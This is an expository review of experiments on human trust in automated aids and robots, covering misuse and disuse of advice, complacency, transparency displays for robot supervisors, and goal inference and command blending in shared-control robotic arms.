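In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe a task in which students searched for a camouflaged soldier. The students saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, each for about three quarters of a second. Roughly half the slides contained a soldier, who was easy to spot in some and not in others. The experimenters told the students that a computer routine, the "contrast detector", scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a person. It displayed either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

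*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* reports an experiment with 91 students, who had either no aid or a detector that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Students with a detector saw its verdict before they answered. Their error rate was .27 on slides where the detector was wrong and .13 on slides where it was right. The researchers counted errors after wrong advice as misuse and errors after right advice as disuse, and concluded that misuse was more common at every level of reliability.

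This is true of the rates but not necessarily of the number of mistakes, because a good aid is rarely wrong. The table applies the two average rates to 200 slides. Its figures are rough because the three groups' rates may have differed and the researchers derived the rates from signal detection curves rather than simple counts.

| Aid's reliability | Errors after wrong advice | Errors after right advice | Student's total errors | Errors if she always obeyed |
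|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.4 | 23.4 | 28.8 | 20 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 19.5 | 33.0 | 50 |
| 60% | 21.6 | 15.6 | 37.2 | 80 |

With the best aid, most of the student's mistakes come from answering wrongly after good advice, and she would do better if she always followed the advice. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe the same problem with alarm systems, where operators often rely on the alarm so little that person and alarm together perform worse than the alarm alone. The .27 may also overstate the harm done by wrong advice, because some of those slides were probably hard for people too, and students might have got them wrong without any aid.

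In other experiments the students answered before seeing the detector's verdict. At the end, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then chose whether to be paid for her own answers or the detector's on ten random slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Of the students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. In a related study, 67% chose their own answers after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

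Dzindolet and colleagues explain the contrast by automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's answer as a shortcut instead of searching for oneself. Advice can invite this shortcut only if it comes first. They rightly call this evidence indirect, because the experiments also measured different things. One counted errors slide by slide, while the other recorded a single choice about payment. The amount at stake was also small. A student who got 40 of the 200 slides wrong, with a detector that got 20 wrong, could expect to lose only one correct answer in ten, or 50 cents, by choosing to be paid for her own work. When the students wrote down their reasons, only 23% said that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

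In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants showed high disuse of both advisors, meaning that they often rejected good advice.

### Mistakes, and reasons for them

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) followed this up with three studies using the same kind of slides. The students at first considered the detector trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

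Some errors reduce trust in an automated aid more than others. In 2006, Poornima Madhavan and colleagues had people search for targets with an aid that erred either only on difficult items or also on ones the participants found easy. When the aid made easy errors, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult items, where they most needed it. They probably reasoned that a machine that misses an obvious target must be even worse at finding a hidden one. That is a sensible inference about a human colleague, but software can fail on an item for reasons unrelated to how hard it looks to a person.

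Yang and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tracked trust from one interaction to the next and found that a failure changed it more than a success did. Their participants also showed outcome bias, judging decisions by how they turned out. The 2006 dissertation *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* found that participants trusted the aid less and thought it less reliable when its errors were recent. Older adults also adapted to the aid's behaviour, but took longer.

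An explanation might therefore prevent an overreaction to one strange mistake, and the third of the 2003 studies tested this. The researchers told some students that the detector looked for human-like shapes, so a similar shape, such as a tree's shadow, could cause an error. After seeing the detector's errors, these students trusted it and relied on it more than students who weren't told. But they relied as much on detectors that performed worse than they did as on detectors that performed better.

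So the explanation removed students' distrust of both good detectors and bad ones, though only the bad ones warranted it. The explanation was accurate, but it did not tell students how often the detector erred. They also could not use it to check whether the detector was right about a particular slide, because the slide disappeared after three quarters of a second. It made every mistake look understandable and therefore easier to forgive. The same explanation might have been more useful if the slide had stayed on the screen so that students could look for the tree.

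Telling operators a system's false-alarm rate can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who used an automatic target recognition system trusted it more when the experimenters told them this rate, even when it was high. They trusted the system equally whether the rate was low or high, which was defensible because its overall reliability was the same in both cases.

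Explaining individual pieces of advice does not always help. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues asked participants to work out which of six simulated ships was hostile, with an aid that highlighted the most likely one. Half the participants were also told why the aid had picked that ship, but the explanation made little difference to how well they did.

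### Watching automation work

An automated adviser's mistakes are easy to notice when feedback follows each answer. Operators who monitor an automated process have to find the mistakes themselves, usually while doing another task.

In studies published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could switch each of the plant's three subsystems between manual and automatic control whenever they liked. One subsystem failed periodically. After each session, the participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand.

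According to Dzindolet and colleagues, some participants were prone to manual control and others to automation, and most kept their choice throughout a session, even after failures. Bonnie Muir's theory predicted that trust would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly, but participants rarely switched to manual control and back in that pattern. They may have been stubborn, but switching would not necessarily have helped, because the subsystem failed under both manual and automatic control. This makes trust harder to infer from behaviour, because an operator's trust can fall a long way before she switches control.

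In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied how well people notice automation failures. Participants in a simple flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any fault that the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants in the constant group missed many more of these faults, but they did not neglect the gauges in this way when monitoring them was their only task.

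This is the classic evidence for complacency. Uneven performance kept people alert, which is uncomfortable for designers who want automation to behave consistently, but it doesn't mean they should make automation erratic. The number of missed faults also doesn't prove that participants checked the gauges too rarely. Checking took time from two other tasks, and Moray's point that rare checking can be sensible applies here. Judging fairly whether participants were complacent would require a standard for how often a careful operator should check.

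Endsley and Kiris based their account of out-of-the-loop operators on a 1995 experiment in which participants made navigation decisions for a car trip, with an expert system that took over varying amounts of the decision. The system then failed, and participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had done the task by hand. They had perceived the basic facts about as well (level 1 of situation awareness) but understood them less well (level 2). Intermediate levels of automation, which kept the person involved in the decision, did less harm.

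Because the participants had taken in the facts, Endsley and Kiris attributed the problem mostly to passive processing. If they are right, the man with the robotic arm might read a good reason for every movement and still be slow to take over, because he has not been planning the movements himself.

### Showing confidence and showing the reasoning

So far, information has mostly changed how much people trusted a machine. It would be more useful if it led them to follow good advice more and bad advice less. Two experiments on displays come closer to that result, but their findings conflict on which display helps.

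In a 2006 study, Jennifer McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave pilots a decision aid for in-flight icing. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. Others also saw a graph of its current confidence (high, variable or low), updated for each case. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), pilots with the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice. Many said they rejected any advice given with low confidence, which was a mistake when the advice was right.

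In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A good choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, how much each factor mattered for that mission, and conditions such as rain along the route. An automated "Recommender" proposed one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had 25 seconds to accept its recommendation or choose the other vehicle, and learned afterwards whether they and the Recommender had been right.

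Every student completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The low-transparency display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to travel time, fuel and discovery, using the height of the rows in a table. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each of the three, and bar graphs of its scores, with symbols for the conditions it had taken into account. Students could catch a mistake by comparing the graphs with the map. If it was raining on the route but the graph had no rain symbol, the Recommender had overlooked the rain. The researchers also planted a few harmless errors in missions where the advice was right, so that students could not reject a plan as soon as they found something wrong.

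About half the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew from training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. The last column below is calculated from the two reported rates.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct choices per 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, no confidence label | 85% | 72% | 82 |
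| High transparency, no confidence label | 91% | 73% | 86.5 |
| Low transparency, confidence label | 87% | 72% | 83 |
| High transparency, confidence label | 91% | 73% | 86.5 |

With the high-transparency display, students distinguished good advice from bad more accurately (d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15), decided about a second faster and reported slightly less workload. With the low-transparency display, they did about as well as they had in unaided practice beforehand, when they chose correctly on 82% to 84% of missions. The Recommender therefore seems to have added little unless students could see its calculations. The comparison with practice is rough, because practice came first and lasted only 20 missions.

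But almost all of the gain came from accepting more correct advice. The students had everything they needed to catch the Recommender's errors, yet they still accepted more than a quarter of its wrong plans. They seem to have used the graphs more to confirm a plan than to look for faults in it. Their trust also rose, from 2.41 to 2.60 on a five-point scale, although the Recommender's reliability hadn't changed and they got no better at rejecting its mistakes.

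The 2024 study was partly an attempt to replicate earlier vehicle-management experiments by the same research group, two of which had also found that transparency made people both better at telling good advice from bad and more inclined to agree with the automation. In another of those experiments, by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), participants were told before each block of missions how reliable the automation would be. High transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability, perhaps because they then looked less closely. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, however, people became worse at telling good advice from bad when transparency increased. That result is probably an exception, since reviews of the field find a benefit more often than not, but it means that transparency can't be assumed to be harmless.

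The confidence label made no overall difference in the 2024 experiment, although students did use it. When the label showed high confidence, they accepted more of the Recommender's correct advice (91% against 87%) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64% against 74%). The label changed how willing they were to agree, but not how well they judged which plans were wrong. High and low confidence came up equally often, so the increases and decreases in agreement roughly cancelled out.

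Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that information about the aid's confidence helped the pilots and not the students because low confidence meant something different in each study. The students' Recommender was right 60% of the time when it was only "somewhat" confident, so a student with no opinion of her own should still have followed it. The pilots' aid was right on 89% of cases with high confidence but only 25% with low confidence. If there are two options and high and low confidence are equally common, a pilot who always follows the aid is right 57% of the time, while one who does the opposite of every low-confidence recommendation is right 82% of the time. The same strategy would lower a student's score from 75% to 65%.

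The students could have used the label better by following highly confident advice and working out the other missions themselves. At their unaided level of skill, this would have produced about 86 or 87 correct choices in 100. Students with the high-transparency display already did that well without a label, so it could add little. The label could have helped students with the low-transparency display, but their accuracy improved by almost nothing.

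Other experiments on confidence displays have had similarly mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley, in 2017 and 2019, had people judge whether blue or orange dots dominated an image. Showing them how certain the automated aid was did not improve their use of the aid, whether its certainty was given as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1. Wiczorek and colleagues found in 2014 that graded alarms ("ok", "potentially too high", "too high") worked better than simple ones. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect the results differed because Wiczorek's participants had a second task to do at the same time. A busy operator cannot check everything, so a cue about where to look is more useful. If they are right, confidence displays may help more in a cockpit than in the laboratory.

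### Prompting people who trust too much

All these displays rely on the operator to notice the information they show. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tried to detect misplaced trust from people's behaviour and interrupt it.

Okamura and Yamada start from three probabilities: that the automation will succeed at a task (P_auto), that the operator will succeed by hand (P_man), and the operator's own estimate of P_auto, which they treat as her trust. She overtrusts the automation if she thinks it is better than she is when P_man > P_auto. Her belief can't be observed directly, but if she hands over the task, she presumably thinks the automation is better. To detect overtrust, software therefore needs only her choice and estimates of P_man and P_auto. This definition is narrower than the usual one. An operator who believes that a 50% reliable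 robot is 70% reliable overtrusts it in the ordinary sense, but Okamura and Yamada's method would flag her only if she relied on it when she could do better by hand.

An online experiment tested the method with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either accepted the drone's automatic inspection or looked at a road image and decided for themselves. In good weather, the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and its reliability fell to 50%, while participants who judged the images themselves were still right more than 80% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drop in reliability the whole time.

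Participants in the control group, who saw the indicator and heard the thunder, inspected by hand at 15% of checkpoints in good weather and 22% in bad weather, which was not a significant change. Participants in four other groups received a cue if they chose automatic inspection in the storm and had also chosen it for at least one of the previous two checkpoints. The cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

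The sentence worked best. People who saw it inspected by hand at 63% of checkpoints in the bad-weather period, and they were the only group to do so significantly more than the control group. Their discrimination was also significantly better (d′ of 0.92 against 0.38). They got 72% of inspections right against 60%, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. This may be because each group had only 18 to 29 people and the comparison covered six checkpoints. The gain is about what one would expect when people switch from a 50% reliable inspection to their own, much better one.

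It is less clear whether the cue corrected anyone's trust, because Okamura and Yamada did not ask participants how much they trusted the drone. Inspecting by hand was always the better choice during the storm, so a person who understood the drone's limits would have behaved the same as one who just obeyed the cue. Telling them apart would require the weather to clear or the cue to be wrong sometimes. The experimenters also set the drone's reliability themselves, so the software had information that real systems often lack.

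### Students, coupons and professionals

Many of these participants were students. Those in the 2024 experiment were 20 years old on average and could earn at most 30 Australian dollars. Okamura and Yamada recruited people aged 20 to 69 online, but 78 of their 194 recruits flew the drone off course and did not finish, so those who finished were probably better than average at the task.

Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. An operator who will be held responsible for an accident might check advice more carefully than a student does. She might also follow it more often, because a mistake is easier to defend if the machine recommended it. Experiments that reward participants with cafeteria coupons or course credit cannot show which response is more common.

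Professionals sometimes respond to advice differently from other people. In *Leading the Convoy*, civilian and military participants chose routes for a convoy with advice from a person and from an automated tool, and the two groups differed in which advice they relied on. But automation can still influence experts. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers found simulated human targets better with an aid that highlighted them, especially at night. The aid was more likely to highlight hostile targets in some conditions and friendly ones in others, and this affected how readily the soldiers identified a highlighted figure as hostile or friendly.

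Professionals also use automation differently. Tatasciore and colleagues note that experts in realistic studies often supervise a system and step in when necessary, rather than receiving a series of isolated recommendations. A display that helps someone accept or reject a plan within 25 seconds may not help someone who has to notice, unprompted, that a plan has gone wrong.

The link between trust and behaviour may depend on experience. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared certified airport screeners with novices who used the same diagnostic aid. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but the certified screeners followed the aid more. Novices who trusted the aid more also followed it more, while trust and behaviour were not significantly correlated among the certified screeners. If that holds generally, a trust questionnaire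 that predicts how students behave could fail to predict how professionals behave. But the analysis included only 12 certified screeners, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

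## Experiments with operators who supervise robots

Researchers, many of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, have tested the SAT model on people who supervise robots. They typically start with a display of the robot's status or proposed action, then add its reasoning, and then forecasts or information about uncertainty.

### A robot that travels with soldiers

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students watch a simulated ground robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers along a fixed path on a map. Fifteen students saw only four icons showing the status of the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communication. Another fifteen also saw coloured zones that gave reasons for changes in status, such as a red zone where the enemy might jam the robot's radio. The remaining fifteen saw all of this plus a forecast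 of the robot's status at the end of the route, with fainter zones where the information was uncertain.

The students rated their trust before and after the task on an adapted version of Jian's questionnaire, with scores from 11 to 77. During the task they also answered questions that tested their situation awareness, including why the robot's resources had dropped.

| Display | Trust before | Trust after | Correct answers to "why" |
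|---|---|---|---|
| Status only | 54.6 | 52.7 | 31% |
| Status and reasons | 57.2 | 60.7 | 86% |
| Status, reasons and forecasts | 61.5 | 60.1 | 79% |

Trust rose only among students who saw reasons without forecasts, but the evidence for this is weak. The change in trust depended on the display (p = .045), but no two groups differed significantly. The groups' initial trust also differed by as much as seven points, twice the largest change, and another trust questionnaire did not show the pattern. The study also cannot show whether more trust was appropriate, because the students only watched the robot and never had to decide whether to overrule it.

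A combined test of four situation awareness questions that all the students could answer was significant (p = .014), although the abstract reports no significant differences in situation awareness. No single comparison was significant. The group averages on these questions were 78%, 78% and 76%, so the difference did not favour the fuller displays.

The researchers left the "why" question out of this comparison because students who saw only the status icons had no way to know the answer. The correct answer for these students was "I don't know". If the researchers scored them that way, most of these students' answers gave a reason that the display did not support. This fits Lee and See's view that people fill in a machine's process when they can't see it.

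Of the students with the fullest display, 12 named the current status icons as useful, three named the zones, and none named the forecasts. Boyce and colleagues concluded that these students had fallen back on the basic display. But they answered questions about the zones roughly as well as the students without forecasts, so they must have looked at the zones. They probably ignored only the forecasts.

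Selkowitz and colleagues tested a similar robot in 2016, and this time forecasts helped. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, describes the experiment. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about its status, its reasoning and what would happen next. Adding forecasts to a display of status and reasons improved their answers about reasoning and about what would happen next, and raised their trust. When the display also included uncertainty, neither situation awareness nor trust was significantly better than with the simpler displays. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also reported that adding uncertainty did not raise trust, but Selkowitz was a co-author and the data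 may overlap.

### Plans for several vehicles

Experiments provide a better test when operators can reject a robot's plan. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Participants also received intelligence messages, some relevant to the choice, and had to judge whether the recommended plan was better than the backup.

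Every participant used three displays. The first showed only the agent's plans. The second added the reasons for them, such as the speed and capabilities of each vehicle, and the third also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. The table uses the rates in Bhaskara's review, with the first row calculated from the reported gains.

| Display | Right recommendation accepted | Wrong recommendation rejected |
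|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing reasons helped participants both to accept good plans and to reject bad ones. Adding information about uncertainty made them much better at rejecting bad plans without making them reject more good ones. A rough calculation from these averages gives d′ values of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1, so participants became better at telling good plans from bad, not merely more suspicious. They also trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the simplest, and in this case their judgment improved too.

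Tatasciore's confidence labels did not produce a similar improvement, perhaps because each label rated a recommendation as a whole, while Mercado's agent identified which part of the plan was uncertain. With a specific warning, such as that fog may slow a vehicle, an operator knows what to check.

Stowers and colleagues evaluated a related interface in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016). Performance improved when the interface displayed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. Bhaskara notes that they did not publish the full statistics, so it is unclear whether either change was statistically significant.

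### The convoy studies

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence that a display can show too much. In its two experiments, an operator guided a simulated convoy made up of her own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, an agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour, and the operator had to accept it or keep to the original route.

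RoboLeader made six recommendations in each half-hour mission, and two of them were wrong. To catch these, operators had to read messages from their commander about whether the hazards on the map were real or had cleared. The commander's messages arrived mixed in with others meant for different units. The operators also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions about their surroundings. (Three recruits fell asleep during their sessions, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.)

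Sixty people, mostly in their early twenties, completed the first experiment, with 20 people receiving each type of message:

- The basic message only recommended a change of route.
- The message with a reason also named the hazard, such as dense fog.
- The message with a reason and a time also gave the age of the hazard report, such as one hour or six.

The hazard and the age of the report both belong to the agent's reasoning, level 2 of the SAT model, so the experiment did not test forecasts. The table shows the average operator's results over three missions. (The published averages do not add up exactly.)

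| Message | Wrong detours accepted (of 6) | Right detours rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 58.6 |
| With a reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 54.4 |
| With a reason and a time | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 61.6 |

Wright and colleagues measured complacency by the number of wrong detours operators accepted. That number fell by about two thirds when the message included a reason, then rose most of the way back when it also included a time. Both changes were statistically significant. Operators also made more correct decisions in total when the message included a reason, and fewer when a time was added, but the gain narrowly missed significance (p = .053) and the loss was not significant.

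Giving the reason helped a surprising amount, since all the operators could already see the hazards as icons on the map. They had also trained for about an hour and a half and had to show that they knew every icon. A likely explanation is that the reason linked the recommendation to a specific hazard, which the operator would otherwise have had to do herself. If RoboLeader gave fog as the reason for a detour, for example, she might remember that the commander had just reported that the fog had cleared.

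It is harder to explain why telling operators the age of the report did harm. Wright and colleagues propose that this information was ambiguous and began to overwhelm people. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) also concluded from operators' eye movements that those with the basic message were probably complacent, while those with the most information were more likely overwhelmed.

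But the main report contains little sign of overload. Operators who saw the time did not report a higher overall workload than the others. They felt less time pressure and less frustration than operators who saw only the reason, and they answered questions about objects and people around the convoy better. They may have been relaxed because they were leaving more decisions to RoboLeader, which would be complacency rather than overload.

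Operators may also have accepted wrong detours out of caution. The experimenters had told all of them that the detour would be at least as safe as the original route, so an operator who could not tell whether a six-hour-old report of fog still held risked little by accepting the detour. This was scored as a mistake and would waste time on a real mission, but a cautious person might still do it. The count of wrong detours can't distinguish such caution from failure to check.

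Operators who received a reason without a time made the best decisions, but they reported the lowest trust and gave the system the lowest usability ratings. Their trust was significantly lower than that of operators who also saw the time, but not significantly lower than that of operators who received the basic message. A designer who chose among the three messages based on trust and usability ratings would have rejected the one that led to the best decisions.

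In the second experiment, the map also showed possible hazards along the detour, so operators could compare the two routes. RoboLeader's reasons now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The age of the report still seemed to lead to quick, poor decisions. An explanation therefore seems to help most when the operator has little other information for checking the robot.

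### Scouts and guides that make mistakes

RoboLeader was equally reliable whatever its messages contained, but in 2016 Ning Wang, David Pynadath and Susan Hill varied a robot's ability as well as its explanations. Their participants worked with a simulated scouting robot that searched buildings for danger and advised them whether to put on protective gear. Some received only the robot's advice, while others also learned how confident it was or what its sensors had detected. Explanations helped mainly when the robot's ability was low. This makes sense, since a person can use an explanation to catch errors only if the robot makes some. A test with a nearly perfect robot could therefore fail to show that an explanation is useful.

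People don't always act on the robot errors they see. In an experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016), participants first watched a guide robot lead the way, and half of them saw it perform badly. The experimenters then filled the building with smoke and set off a fire alarm. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, report that participants followed the robot even if they had seen it fail or noticed that it was going the wrong way.

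This surprised Robinette's team, because people in their earlier experiments in virtual buildings had not followed a robot that had made mistakes. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that real danger may increase overtrust, and that a frightened person may be glad to share responsibility with the robot. Both are plausible, but in a real building participants may also have assumed that the organisers would not let a robot lead them into harm. They may have treated the earlier failure as a fluke too, since seeing a robot take a wrong turn doesn't show why it happened or whether it will happen again.

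Ullrich and colleagues tested how overtrust develops by asking 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the robot and call for help if it had failed. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row, and participants who chose the trip on all three days lost the cat.

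Trust rose quickly with each successful day, and people checked less often. Some participants had also seen a demonstration of the robot's skill or read other users' reports, but they mostly ignored these or soon stopped using them. The cat was imaginary, and checking less often is reasonable after weeks without a fault. Still, the result suggests that supervisors' own recent experience can outweigh what they learned beforehand.

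### What the reviews add

Bhaskara found only five studies that compared levels of transparency in this way, including Mercado's and the convoy work. Each measured a different set of outcomes.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting and rejecting advice correctly | 3 | Reasons generally helped; further detail had mixed effects |
| Situation awareness | 1 | Forecasts helped, but not clearly when uncertainty was added |
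| Trust | 3 | Inconsistent |
| Usability | 3 | Inconsistent |
| Speed | 3 | Slower with more information in one study |
| Workload | 3 | No significant difference |

Another of the five experiments, by Wright and colleagues in 2015, measured how much fuel people used while directing a team of soldiers and a robot. Participants used less fuel when they saw the agent's reasons, but fuel use rose again when they also saw predictions of how each route would affect resources. Battery use did not follow this pattern.

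Bhaskara did not calculate a pooled effect size, and an average across these studies would have meant little because "transparency" covered forecasts in some of them, uncertainty in others and the age of a report in the convoy study. These differences in what each team added to the display may explain why the results differ on whether more transparency raises trust.

Jessie Chen, who helped develop the SAT model and worked on several of these experiments, gave a more favourable summary in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021). She concluded that operators perform better and calibrate their trust better as transparency increases, and that their workload does not rise significantly. The convoy results do not fit this simple trend. Chen acknowledged exceptions, including the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, after which she warned that forecasts may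 make people overtrust an unreliable agent. An agent that plans badly may also predict badly, and a precise forecast can make its plan look better than it is.

Chen also notes that an agent's reliability may affect trust more than its transparency does, and that culture matters. In a study by Chien and colleagues with participants from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, the Taiwanese participants were more inclined than the others to accept recommendations from an agent that did not explain itself, so results from American students may not hold in other countries.

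A later systematic review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found promising effects of transparency on situation awareness and performance, without a matching increase in workload. This broadly supports Chen's summary, but a favourable trend across studies does not mean that each added layer of information helps.

### The cost in attention

Organisations automate work partly to free people's attention. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled experiments on the effects of automating more or less of a task. With more automation, people generally performed better and had less work while the automation functioned well, but they had poorer situation awareness and coped worse when it failed. Transparency is meant to restore some of that awareness. One objection is that an operator who follows every reason and forecast the system gives uses up the attention that automation was supposed to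 free.

The workload results are only weak evidence against this objection. Most come from questionnaires given to small groups, which could easily miss a modest increase. In the convoy study, the simulation also paused from the moment the operator acknowledged a recommendation until she decided, so she could think about the reason without missing anything on the cameras. The driver of a real convoy would not get that pause. Operators who ignore part of a display, as Boyce's students seem to have ignored the forecasts, avoid the work of reading it but also get no benefit from it.

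Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, accepts that an operator cannot keep up with all the information a capable machine has and still save much effort, but he argues that explanation doesn't all have to happen during the task. The operator can settle goals and methods with the machine beforehand, so that fewer of its actions are surprising, and review its decisions afterwards. Someone using a robotic arm at a meal could learn in advance that it always steers around glass, so a sudden swing would need little or no explanation. If the swing was still puzzling, the user could watch a replay after the meal.

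The evidence suggests that preparing operators beforehand cannot replace explaining the robot's actions during the task. Ullrich's participants soon disregarded what they had learned about the feeding robot beforehand. The students in Dzindolet's experiment learned in advance why the detector made mistakes, and then relied on good and bad detectors alike. Wright's operators all received the same training, but those who also received a reason with each recommendation accepted far fewer wrong detours. None of the experiments that added information to the display step by step tested whether explaining the robot's decisions after a mission would have worked as well on the next one.

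## Experiments in which a person and a robot steer together

Someone who steers a robotic arm together with its software has to work out from the combined movement what the software contributed and why, usually while still steering. An operator who can accept or reject a robot's plan at least knows what the robot proposed.

### How software infers the goal and blends the commands

Most systems of this kind start from a list of possible goals, such as the objects on a table. The software gives each goal a probability and updates it from the user's joystick commands. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) does this with Bayes' rule, which makes a goal's new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by the likelihood that someone with that goal would give the latest command.

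To calculate the likelihood of a command, the software assumes that people usually push in a direction that brings the arm closer to what they want. The likelihood is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is higher the closer the command would bring the arm to the goal. The constant β sets how much each command counts. If β is zero, the software treats the commands as random and learns nothing from them. A very high β makes it treat every push as deliberate, which would be a bad assumption about a user with a tremor.

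Suppose a cup stands on the left and a bottle on the right. The software starts with equal probabilities, and every push towards an object triples the odds that the user wants it. The user wants the cup but first pushes right twice to get the arm around a jug, so the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the bottle. One push to the left only lowers them to 3 to 1, and the cup becomes the likelier goal only after the third. Real software updates much faster (Mullen's ran 1,000 times a second) and each command changes the odds much less, but it can lag behind the user's intention in the same way.

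The software then combines the two commands, most simply with a weighted average that Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa helped to popularise in 2012 and 2013:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the user's command, u_r is the robot's, and u is the command the arm carries out. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the robot's share of the control, and in many systems it rises with the software's confidence in the inferred goal. If α is 0.7 and the user pushes fully left towards the cup (−1) while the robot steers fully right towards the bottle (+1), then u = 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (+1) = 0.4. The arm moves right at 40% of full speed even though the user is pushing left.

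The same disagreement looks different at other values of α:

| α | Result | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | The arm moves left at half speed |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | The arm crawls left |
| 0.5 | 0 | The arm stands still |
| 0.7 | +0.4 | The arm moves right |
| 0.99 | +0.98 | The arm moves right at almost full speed |

All of these values except 0.7 come from experiments. Mullen and colleagues set α at 0.4, and *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) used 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99. When the arm moves slowly or stands still, the user may not recognize a disagreement with the software. They could easily suspect a weak motor, although the software is working as designed and has picked the wrong object.

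Some systems assist the user while the goal is still uncertain. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compares this approach with the usual one, in which the software predicts a goal and then helps the user reach it. Mullen's robot also assists under uncertainty, choosing the action that is best on average across the likely goals. A display that highlighted one object would be misleading for such a robot, since the arm may be heading for a point between two objects.

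### Three causes of the same movement

Even a user who knows the blending formula can't work out what the software is doing. He knows his own command (−1) and sees the result (0.4), but he doesn't know α or u_r. A robot that steers fully right with α at 0.7 produces the same movement as one that steers right at 75% with α at 0.8. He can let go of the joystick to see which way the robot pushes, but he still won't know why. The software may have inferred that he wants the bottle, it may be taking the arm around a glass on the way to the cup, or a fault may be driving the arm to the right.

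Each cause should change the operator's trust differently. A wrong inference about the goal is a reason to lose some trust in the arm's goal inference but not in its obstacle detection. A detour around a glass is a reason to trust the arm a little more. After a fault, the operator should stop the arm and not trust it again until somebody has repaired it.

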